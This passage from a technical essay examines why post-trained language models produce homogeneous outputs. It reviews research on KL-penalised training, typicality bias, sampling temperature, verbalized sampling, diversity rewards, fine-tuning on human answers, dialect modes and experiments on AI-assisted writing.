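At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by more than $10^{43}$. A reward model only estimates what people like, so a gap of that size could easily be noise. Training would still turn it into near certainty, even with unlimited computing and perfect optimisation.

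*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is right, but users will never see an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$.

### Why familiar answers score higher

The formula takes the scores as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of the differences between them to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with these habits would give a familiar answer a higher score than an equally good unfamiliar one. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*. They use the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity, so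 that, leaving out noise,

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the new term becomes $p_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which gives

$$p^*(y|x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

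The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power above 1. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. Cubing probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 38% to 64%. Drawing whole answers from the reference distribution at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but here training has built it into the model.

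To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

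This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence of how much sameness results. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect real quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the power for a commercial model can't be calculated from these estimates alone.

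The method has a related limitation at any value of $\alpha$. It scores each answer separately, so it does not detect sameness across many answers. A rater can reasonably prefer "time is a river" to "time is a healer", and no rater sees the river metaphor often enough to notice the repetition. Collecting more ratings would not help if the raters share similar tastes.

### Practising on tasks with checkable answers

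In the third stage, a computer does the scoring. A maths answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. All correct answers get the same score, so according to the formula their proportions should stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a rare correct answer stays rare. They want every good answer to be likely, which is a stricter standard than matching the variety of human writing. If the reference model had human proportions, training would preserve them.

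In practice, training narrows the range of answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with full marks for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number. This was usually 1, which it had favoured from the start, but the formula cannot explain any run that ended on 2.

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to the limited batch of sampled answers used in each training step, which biases learning towards the answers that happened to be sampled. A correct answer missing from one batch becomes less probable relative to those in it, and is then less likely to appear in the next.

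The narrowing can hurt even where only correctness counts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that this training often makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it within many attempts. They recommend a different measure of distance from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues expect less from changing the measure, because in their analysis the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more.

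According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average score creates the pressure towards a single answer, and the penalty only resists it. If the river scores 1 and the thief 0.9, a model gets the highest average by always choosing the river. The paper proposes dividing each score by the answer's current probability, which would lead the model to choose the river about 53% of the time and the thief about 47%, in proportion to their scores.

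GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the scores of rare good answers by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. The river, the thief and the healer would then each appear a third of the time. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced the two numbers about equally often. Both changes keep reinforcement learning and alter only what it maximises, so the collapse is "designed" in the sense that developers could choose a different objective.

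### One family of models, stage by stage

The formulas describe ideal training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures the losses in actual models, using OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage. The study compares 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each request. They belong to three lines that go back to the same base model:

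- *Think* learned from about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all by two other AI models. Preference training and practice on checkable tasks followed.
- *Instruct* took the Think model after its imitation stage and retrained it on about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. It then went through the same two later stages.
- *RL-Zero* skipped imitation and preferences and went straight to reinforcement learning.

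The next table gives the average change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Sampling settings do not explain losses of this size. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6, with a matching change in the top-p cut-off, caused a loss of only 11%.

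Think lost most of its variety in the imitation stage, probably because its two teachers gave similar answers. Preference training then had little left to remove. Instruct began its own imitation stage from that reduced level, so its figure of −38 includes a recovery. Training on broader examples restored a good part of the variety lost to the narrower ones, although retraining may have increased variety regardless of the examples used. Preference training then removed much of what Instruct had regained.

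Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, so the study suggests that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much remains. However, two lines that share an imitation stage are weak evidence that this level is a general minimum.

There are two reasons to be cautious about taking RL-Zero's 93% as evidence that reinforcement learning is not to blame for the loss of variety. First, the reinforcement learning in these models had no KL penalty, so it was not the procedure that the formula describes. Second, RL-Zero improved less than Think and Instruct. It solved 50% to 61% of school maths problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. When an AI judge compared stories with the base model's, RL-Zero's won only about half the time, while those of the other two lines won about 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have kept its variety because its storytelling had hardly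 changed.

The loss was mainly in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Many of its stories were much the same but worded differently. On PRISM, a set of requests that includes contested questions about values, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

The researchers also tested whether the visible reasoning caused the low variety, since a model that reasons before answering might keep arriving at the same answer. They started Think's answers with an empty reasoning section, so that it replied directly. On most tasks variety stayed about as low as before, while accuracy in algebra fell from 77% to 49%. The study concludes that the loss of variety is in the model's parameters and that suppressing the reasoning never restores it.

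Its own measurements for summaries do not fit that conclusion. When Think summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, beating human-written references 13% of the time instead of 38%, so some of the recovered variety may have come from mistakes.

### Counting only the good answers

Answers can be wrong in endless ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will often look less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes *effective semantic diversity*, a measure that counts only variety among good answers. The researchers had models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs were different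 if they produced different outputs from the same test inputs. In its simplest form, the measure is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs written.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes 32 programs before preference training, and that 8 of them work and are all different. Its score is 8/32, or 25%. After training, 28 of its 32 programs work but only 14 of those are distinct, so its score rises to 14/32, or 44%. Half of the working programs are now duplicates, up from none, but the user has more distinct working programs to choose from.

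Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training had higher effective diversity than models with imitation training alone, by about 0.8 standard deviations. But when only valid programs were compared, the models with preference training repeated themselves more.

The result for creative writing is harder to interpret because the measure combines quality with diversity. An AI judge rated the quality of the stories and how similar they were, and each pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the pair's dissimilarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 each and a dissimilarity of 0.8 score 0.2, while two with a quality of 0.9 each and a dissimilarity of 0.5 score about 0.4. Preference-trained models scored higher on this measure, but their stories were clearly more alike before the adjustment for quality.

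Which measure of diversity to use depends on whether the concern is sameness among one person's drafts or across many people's. Someone who asks for 32 drafts and keeps the best few should care about effective diversity. If a thousand people each take the first draft they get, better drafts do not make up for their similarity.

The OLMo 3 study also separated correct answers from the rest, and the results varied by task. These are the diversity scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model:

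| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers only: base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| School maths | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |

In programming, most of the lost variety consisted of errors. When models followed instructions, such as requests for a certain format or length, errors made up almost none of the lost variety, and the correct answers became much more alike. Metaphors can't be checked this way, because no test separates the correct ones from the rest.

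### What developers can change

Much of the narrowing comes from decisions that developers could make differently. They choose who writes the example answers, how many sources to use, what format the model trains in, how strong the penalty is, and whether a tiny lead in score should count. They can therefore keep the language model and the reinforcement learning and still aim for more varied answers. This makes the claim that engineers cannot remove sameness because it comes from the way the models work a weak one for this stage of training.

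Any training objective would narrow the range of answers somewhat, because improving answers means making bad ones less likely. Someone also has to decide which answers are good. GX-Chen and colleagues' method needs a threshold above which all answers count as equally good. Setting that threshold is easy for a sum, but for a metaphor or a dialect it is a judgement of taste. If the reward model scores a dialect as bad writing, a method that spreads probability evenly over the good answers will still exclude it.

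The raters' taste is harder to change than the formula. Developers could recruit different raters, or estimate the typicality bias and subtract it from the scores. But if users share the bias, they will like each corrected answer slightly less, and the benefit will appear only across more answers than any one user sees.

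## What technical remedies achieve and where they stop

Developers and users can make a language model's output more varied without first changing anyone's taste. They can adjust how the software picks each word, reword the request, give the model more material to start from, or retrain it. In some tests, retraining raised a model's variety to the human level, so it comes closest to refuting the argument's third step, that engineers can reduce the sameness but not remove it.

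### Drawing again and raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to ask the model again, but this helps little when an answer is very unlikely. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance of appearing at least once. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city in the world.

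A higher temperature makes rare answers more likely, but it does the same for nonsense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "river" has a probability of 90%, "thief" 6% and "healer" 2%, and that 20,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 2% equally. Raising the temperature then has this effect:

| Temperature | River | Thief | Healer | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
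| 1.5 | 30% | 5% | 2% | 63% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 94% |

Each of the 20,000 nonsense answers remains unlikely, but at a temperature of 2 they are so likely in total that almost every answer is wrong. Even then, "river" is nearly four times as likely as "thief".

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of *shape calibration*, meaning that the probabilities fall too steeply among the good tokens and then trail off in a long tail. Cut-offs such as top-p are meant to remove the tail, but they only work if the model ranks good tokens above bad ones, which is *order calibration*. To test the ranking, the researchers added each candidate token separately to a partial answer, let the model finish the text in the most probable way, and had an AI judge decide whether the result was acceptable. Good tokens appeared far down the ranking among bad ones, so every cut-off either lost good tokens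 or admitted bad ones. Larger models ranked them only slightly better.

The researchers also tried a filter that restricted the first two tokens of each answer to those the judge had accepted. They sampled the rest as usual. The embedding diversity of the answers was 0.40, against 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The standard deviations across cases were 0.11 to 0.15, so the advantage over the best cut-off is uncertain.

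The losses grow with the length of the answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity as

$$\text{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

where $V$ is the set of valid answers and $H(\tilde p)$ is the entropy, in natural logarithms, of the model's probabilities among them. The numerator is an effective number of answers. Three equally likely answers count as 3, while three answers with shares of 98%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.1. The researchers proved a limit for the case where token probabilities fall geometrically and the valid tokens come first. If the temperature is low enough to rule out nearly all errors, diversity cannot be much above $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of points at which the text could validly continue in more than one way. With ten such points, the model effectively uses about a thousandth of the valid answers.

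This measure treats all valid answers as equally desirable, so even a model that matched human writing exactly would fail. This assumption suits random digits, one of the study's test tasks, better than stories.

The fault also differed between tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cut-off set to the right number of tokens at each step gave full variety with no errors. On this task, the model could already produce the variety, but the usual sampling rules put the cut-off in the wrong place.

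### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

*Verbalized sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a way round typicality bias, changes only the request. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each. Adapted to metaphors, the prompt might read:

> Give five metaphors about time, each with its probability. Pick unusual ones, so that every probability is below 0.10.

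The lower the threshold, the more varied the answers become.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a post-trained model tends to give the most typical response to a request. For "Name a US state", that is California, but for a request for a distribution of states, it is a range of states that can resemble the distribution in the original training text. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for all 50 states were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of such text. With the direct request, models kept repeating California and Texas.

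Verbalized sampling can vary the plots of stories that share an opening. Three direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," each produced one in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, a childhood friend announces by email in one story that he is moving to Patagonia, in another the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third a DJ collapses behind his turntables.

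In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and compared the method with a plain request for a list:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
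| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers, its coverage score was 93% with a plain request for all the answers and 87% with verbalized sampling. When the instruction was in a different part of the prompt, the scores were 76% and 78% respectively, so the instruction's position mattered more than the probabilities did.

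Zhang and colleagues tracked a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through post-training to measure how much of the lost variety a prompt can restore. The base model had a diversity score of 45% on poems. After preference training, direct requests scored only 11%, but verbalized sampling scored about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety that preference training seems to destroy therefore remains in the model, and a different prompt can recover it.

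Smaller models wrote worse when they had to produce several answers and their probabilities at once. Larger models lost less quality, and their gain in variety was 1.5 to 2 times as large. The extra variety was also useful for training. Small models trained on maths questions generated with verbalized sampling averaged 36% to 38% on later maths tests, depending on the version of the method, against 31% for those trained on questions from direct requests.

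### Combining temperature, prompts and several models

Michal Shur-Ofry, the legal scholar who proposes multiplicity as a principle of AI regulation, has also tested remedies that ordinary users could apply. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to name three influential people of the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They put each question to each model ten times and counted the different answers among the roughly 30 it gave. For comparison, they took the first ten human replies to the same questions on the social network X.

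Then they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1 in the six models that allowed it, added the words "answer from diverse perspectives", or did both. The table gives the average number of different answers per model, with the added words after the question:

| Condition | Historical figures | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 0.3 and added words | 6.7 | 7.0 |
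| Temperature 1 and added words | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | 27 |

Raising the temperature helped more here than research on sampling would suggest, probably because it started so low, at 0.3. Raising it to 1 only restores the probabilities the model learned, and nonsense becomes a problem mostly above that.

Pooling the six models helped little at the low temperature. Their 180 answers contained only ten different historical figures, which shows how similar the models were to one another. With the higher temperature and the added words, the pool contained 37 figures. For television series, the number rose from 17 to 66, and the entropy reached 5.1 bits, against 4.6 for the people on X. But the 30 answers from people can have at most 4.9 bits of entropy, while the models' 180 can have up to 7.5, so only the people were close to their maximum. People who reply in a public thread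 may also avoid names that others have already given, which would make them look more varied than they are.

The new answers were often the same kind as the old ones. Under every condition, almost all the television series were in English. The average share of women among the historical figures rose from 17% to 30%, but in the two models available only through a chat window, the share of non-Western figures rose from zero to only 2% or 3%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact counts are out of date, but the distinction between more items and more kinds of item still applies.

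### Giving the model something to start from

A one-line prompt leaves nearly every choice to the model, which may make the same choices each time it gets that prompt. Ghods, Liu and colleagues called this a "cold-start problem" in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* and tested whether more context would solve it. They collected stories from two Reddit forums. In the first, up to ten people had each written a story from the same short prompt, and models wrote from that prompt too. From the second, they took 100 unrelated stories, gave models the first half of each and had them write the rest.

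With only the short prompt, people's stories were more varied than the models' on every measure of style. The variance of features such as sentence structure and parts of speech was 2.11 for people and between 0.34 and 0.50 for the models. When the models had half a story to work from, their variance was higher than people's, at 1.67 to 2.40 compared with 1.49. Their text was also no longer less varied when measured with embeddings. Supplying 30% or 70% of the story instead of half made little difference, and Ghods and colleagues report that random words increased variety as effectively as human text did.

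If this holds generally, much of the sameness comes from prompts that contain little detail, and users can reduce it by adding their own material. But the comparison has a serious weakness. The short-prompt test compared stories written from the same prompt, whereas the half-story test compared continuations of 100 different stories, which would end differently whoever finished them. A fairer test would compare many endings a model wrote for one opening with many endings people wrote for the same opening.

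The stories still differed in tone despite the extra context. About 30% of the human stories were negative, while the models' stories were more uniformly positive in both collections. Ghods and colleagues wrote the paper for a university class, and according to its opening note, the results reveal more about flawed measures of similarity than about homogenisation. The random-words result is still worth following up, because software can add random material without user effort. String Seed of Thought, a method surveyed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), also uses random strings as a source of variety.

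### Rewarding variety

Developers can also build variety into the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents DARLING, a form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs in meaning from the model's other answers to the same request. If most answers in a batch describe time as a river, a river metaphor with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 earns 0.18, while a thief metaphor with a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.9 earns 0.72. As thief metaphors become common, their difference score falls, which stops the model from replacing one overused metaphor with another.

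Ordinary preference training has no such check on repetition. After training on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users, models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave better and more varied answers with DARLING than with the baseline methods. DARLING kept its advantage over standard reinforcement learning across a range of temperatures. At least by these measures, variety can increase without a loss of quality.

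Newer methods add a control that selects among different kinds of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model with special tokens that each call up a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) uses a similar idea to keep several correct approaches available during reinforcement learning on maths and code. Developers have a commercial reason to care about this variety, because a model that tries only one approach has nothing new to learn from.

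Like the change to the reward that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, DARLING can't rescue a dialect that the reward model scores as bad writing.

### Training on what people actually say

Plain fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence against the claim that sameness is inherent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* sets out to test that claim and cites Xie and Xie as an example of it. Its measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same request match:

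$$C(p) = \sum_x p(x)^2$$

If 50% of people call time a river, 30% a thief and 20% a healer, two people chosen at random will give the same answer 38% of the time. If a model gives those answers 98%, 1% and 1% of the time, two of its answers will match 96% of the time. The model's rate is about 2.5 times the human rate. A ratio of 1 would mean that its answers are as varied as people's.

The paper proves that for human answers $p$ and model answers $q$,

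$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The term under the root is the KL divergence (in natural logarithms), which is the part of the ordinary training penalty that a model can avoid. A model that reduces it to 0.01 can't differ from people by more than 0.1, so in the example two of its answers would match at most 48% of the time. A model that predicts what people say well enough must therefore come close to their variety.

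In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers, and the model chose one. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than roughly 3,000 fine-tuning examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys.

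Fine-tuning on less data could do harm. The fourth model began close to the human level, but early in fine-tuning its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before recovering. In a second experiment, which used human solutions to programming problems, two models were too varied at first and two were too uniform. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

A collision ratio of 1 does not guarantee that a model gives each answer as often as people do. A model that called time a thief 50% of the time, a healer 30% and a river 20% would match people's variety perfectly and still get their preferences wrong. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. For multiple-choice opinion questions, it measured how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, to match the human shares.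 On questions the model had not seen, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. The best single temperature achieved only 0.17, because temperature can't change which answers the model ranks as more likely.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most popular answers given by 100 people. After fine-tuning, the model's answers overlapped somewhat more with the human ones, but about two thirds of the probability was still misplaced. For 20% of the unseen questions, the model produced none of the answers people had given, compared with about 30% before fine-tuning.

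The *Family Feud* training also damaged the model's other writing. The model left about a third of its short stories unfinished, and more of them were about a girl in a village. Its jokes covered more varied subjects but consistently lacked a punchline. Training on very short answers was always likely to cut stories short, and a bigger model might be damaged less.

These results show that a developer with a good sample of human answers can teach a model to vary as much as people do on that kind of question. They refute the general claim that language models can't reproduce human variety. But they don't provide a model with human variety in everything, because most requests have no survey data to train on.

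### When the wording varies but the task does not

Sourati and colleagues doubt that engineered diversity has the same social and cultural roots as human variation, and suspect that some of it is superficial. Teaching materials are one place to check for superficial diversity, because all the names and numbers in a worksheet can change while the task stays the same. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had six models write maths problems and comments on student essays, then compared the results with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers.

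The researchers removed unacceptable outputs, such as unsolvable problems, before measuring variety. They also made a second version of each text with names, numbers and quotations masked. Then they sorted the texts by what a student had to do. In a maths problem, for example, the student might have to calculate an answer or explain somebody else's mistake.

When asked directly, the models produced texts that overlapped 78% more in wording than the human ones and were 51% more similar in meaning. Two prompts for diversity, verbalized sampling and a request for 20 responses with diverse instructional values, cut the overlap in wording by about a third and the similarity in meaning by 28% for the two most advanced models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On maths problems, Gemini with verbalized sampling had an average similarity in meaning of 0.342, against 0.347 for the curriculum, so the problem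 was solved by that standard measure.

The tasks themselves changed much less:

| Share of maths problems that ask students to calculate | |
|---|---|
| Published curriculum | 49% |
| Models, direct request | 81% |
| Models, prompt for diversity | 64% |

When the models were given a direct request, problems that ask students to analyse reasoning or connect two representations each made up less than 1% of their output, and prompts for diversity hardly changed that. For the advanced models, masking names and numbers removed between a quarter and a half of the apparent gain in variety of wording. In response to a direct request, 73% of the models' essay comments asked for a mechanical fix, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments, and prompts for diversity again reduced the models' share only slightly.

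The drop from 81% to 64% closes about half of the gap in calculation problems, so the change is more than superficial. But the replacement problems seldom involved the rarest kinds of work, where a teacher would most want help.

Fine-tuning did not solve this either. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on the human texts for half of the maths units and half of the essay assignments, then tested them on the rest. Calculating and constructing (such as making a graph or an equation) still accounted for 96% of the acceptable maths problems. After this training, 41.5% of the models' essay comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments. Many of the models' questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and only 75% of the models' comments were accurate and relevant.

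This finding is compatible with the survey results, though it appears to contradict them. The maths training set had fewer than 1,477 examples, well below the 3,000 or so that the survey models needed. Choosing from a list of answers is also easier to learn than noticing a contradiction in an essay. More data might narrow the gap in teaching materials, though nobody has shown that it would.

An AI that imitated this curriculum perfectly would still produce calculation problems about half the time. Tan and colleagues therefore consider the human-made materials narrow too, and want investment in teachers' judgement as well as richer data.

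### Naming a group does not reproduce its writing

Users who want their own voice in a text might tell the model who they are. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested this with essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective American university, nearly all written before ChatGPT. Eight models answered the same essay questions twice, first with only the question and then with a few added facts about a real applicant, such as sex, race, home town and whether the parents had degrees.

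The extra facts changed the essays very little. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.95 between the two sets of AI essays, about 0.89 among human essays, and about 0.86 between AI and human essays. A simple classifier could tell human from AI essays almost perfectly, whether or not the model had the facts.

For most racial groups, naming the group made the essays slightly less like those of its members. For Black applicants and for students whose parents had not been to college, naming the group made the essays slightly more like those of its members.

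The vocabulary did change. The models put the facts directly into the text, as in one GPT-4o essay whose narrator felt "like a bridge between two cultures". Human applicants wrote more about time, friends and particular events, while the models wrote more about challenge, growth and resilience, words that were already in the essay questions. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) found that when models answered questions as members of a group, their answers were less varied than people's for every group and type of question.

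*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a second analysis of admission essays, which compared 2,200 human essays with essays by GPT-4. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and concerns about variety remained even after changes to prompts and settings.

These experiments test labels, which are a weak form of context. "Asian, from Salinas, parents with degrees" fits thousands of people and contains nothing about how any of them writes, whereas half a story, as in the experiment by Ghods and colleagues, reveals a great deal about one person's style. The failure of labels therefore shows that a short demographic profile is no substitute for a few pages of an applicant's own writing, but not that a model would fail if it were given those pages.

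### Would a menu of dialects help?

A developer could go further than prompts and train separate modes for different dialects. Alvero and co-authors, who introduced the terms "digital accents" and "homogeneity-by-design", object that adding dialects one at a time repeats the problem on a smaller scale. They argue, roughly, that to build a mode, a company has to decide which texts represent the dialect. The model then learns what is typical of those texts, and every user who selects the mode gets that version. Speakers of the dialect differ by age, town, class and mood, so the mode makes one variety the standard for all of them, and the company ends up with several standards instead of one.

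The total variance of a feature is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. Modes that reproduce only each group's average restore only the variance between groups, so they help little when most of the variation is within groups. In the comparison of male and female scientists' use of the past tense, the spread within each group was nearly fifty times the gap between them. If that spread is a standard deviation and the groups are equally large, separate modes for men and women would restore about 0.01% of the variance.

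A strong dialect marker is different. If 90% of one group and 10% of another use a certain verb form, differences between the groups account for 64% of the variance, and two modes would restore all of that 64%. The objection is therefore nearly decisive for faint digital accents but much weaker for features that clearly separate dialects.

With enough text from enough speakers, a model could also learn the variation within a dialect, not just its average, as small models did with survey answers. That text is hard to get. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), whose title is non-standard German for "Do you understand me?", argues that standard languages and mass schooling produced the large, uniform body of text that made language models possible. Many dialects have no agreed spelling and little written material. A company that builds a dialect mode may first have to choose a spelling and a norm, and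 so create a standard that the dialect never had.

Current models offer some support for the objection. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes their attempts at minority varieties as disproportionately stereotyped or otherwise harmful. It also warns that national AI projects can repeat the pattern by raising one local variety above the others. Models don't always keep to even a rich, well-documented standard. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT often reverts to American English after a request for British English.

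But the objection is about the text that models write, and speakers of a dialect also need models to understand what they type. The same article cites tests in which almost all of the widely used models handled questions in African American English less reliably than questions in standard American English. Training on more dialect would help models understand these speakers, even if the models never learned to write the dialect convincingly.

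Users could supply a sample of their own writing instead of choosing from a menu, so nobody would have to define their dialect. But users would have to do this work themselves, and the default voice would stay the same for everyone who supplied no sample.

### What each remedy recovers

| Remedy | Variety recovered | Variety not recovered | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, looser cut-offs | Answers that cautious settings had suppressed | Good answers that the model ranks among nonsense | Providers, or users who can change the settings |
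| Lists and verbalized sampling | Different plots, jokes and correct answers | About a third of the base model's variety in a test on poems; rare kinds of teaching task | Users, or providers through built-in instructions |
| Pooling several models | More names and titles, if combined with other remedies | Television series in other languages | Users, or services that combine competing models |
| A story opening or random words | Variety of style and, by disputed measures, of meaning | Negative moods | Users, or software that adds random material |
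| Rewards for variety | Differences in meaning and wording, with better quality | Whatever the quality score marks down | Developers |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | A human level of variety in survey answers and, nearly, in programs | Rare kinds of teaching task; most answers to open-ended questions | Developers, and people who supply the answers |
| Naming a demographic group | Mentions of the group | The way its members write | Users |
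| Dialect modes | In principle, differences between dialects | Differences within a dialect, unless the training text is rich enough | Developers, together with speakers |

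## What happens when many people write with the same assistants

A person sees most AI suggestions before anyone else reads them. That person can reject a dull suggestion, or keep it because the deadline is close. Measuring how much of a model's sameness remains after that choice requires experiments with people.

### A shared first idea

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories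 without knowing which writers had received help.

Writers who could request five ideas got ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable a story was. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with access to one idea and by 0.72 with access to five. That sounds negligible, but the stories people wrote alone differed by only 8.1 points from the least to the most typical, so the increases come to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. (A range depends on the two most extreme stories, so these percentages are only a rough guide.)

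The likely reason is *anchoring*, in which later thinking stays close to an early idea. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were about four points more similar to an AI idea than stories by people who worked alone.

Everyone in the experiment who asked for an idea about the sea sent GPT-4 the same request, so the model's sameness was passed on about as directly as possible. Users who write their own prompts add their own material, and very specific prompts from students can even reverse the effect. But real users can also paste whole paragraphs, which the writers in the experiment could not do.

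Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better with AI help and so has a reason to use it, but the stories as a group become less varied. Like raters in preference training, judges who read one story at a time notice the improvement but not the loss of variety. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern in later work that included caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

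### The average across experiments

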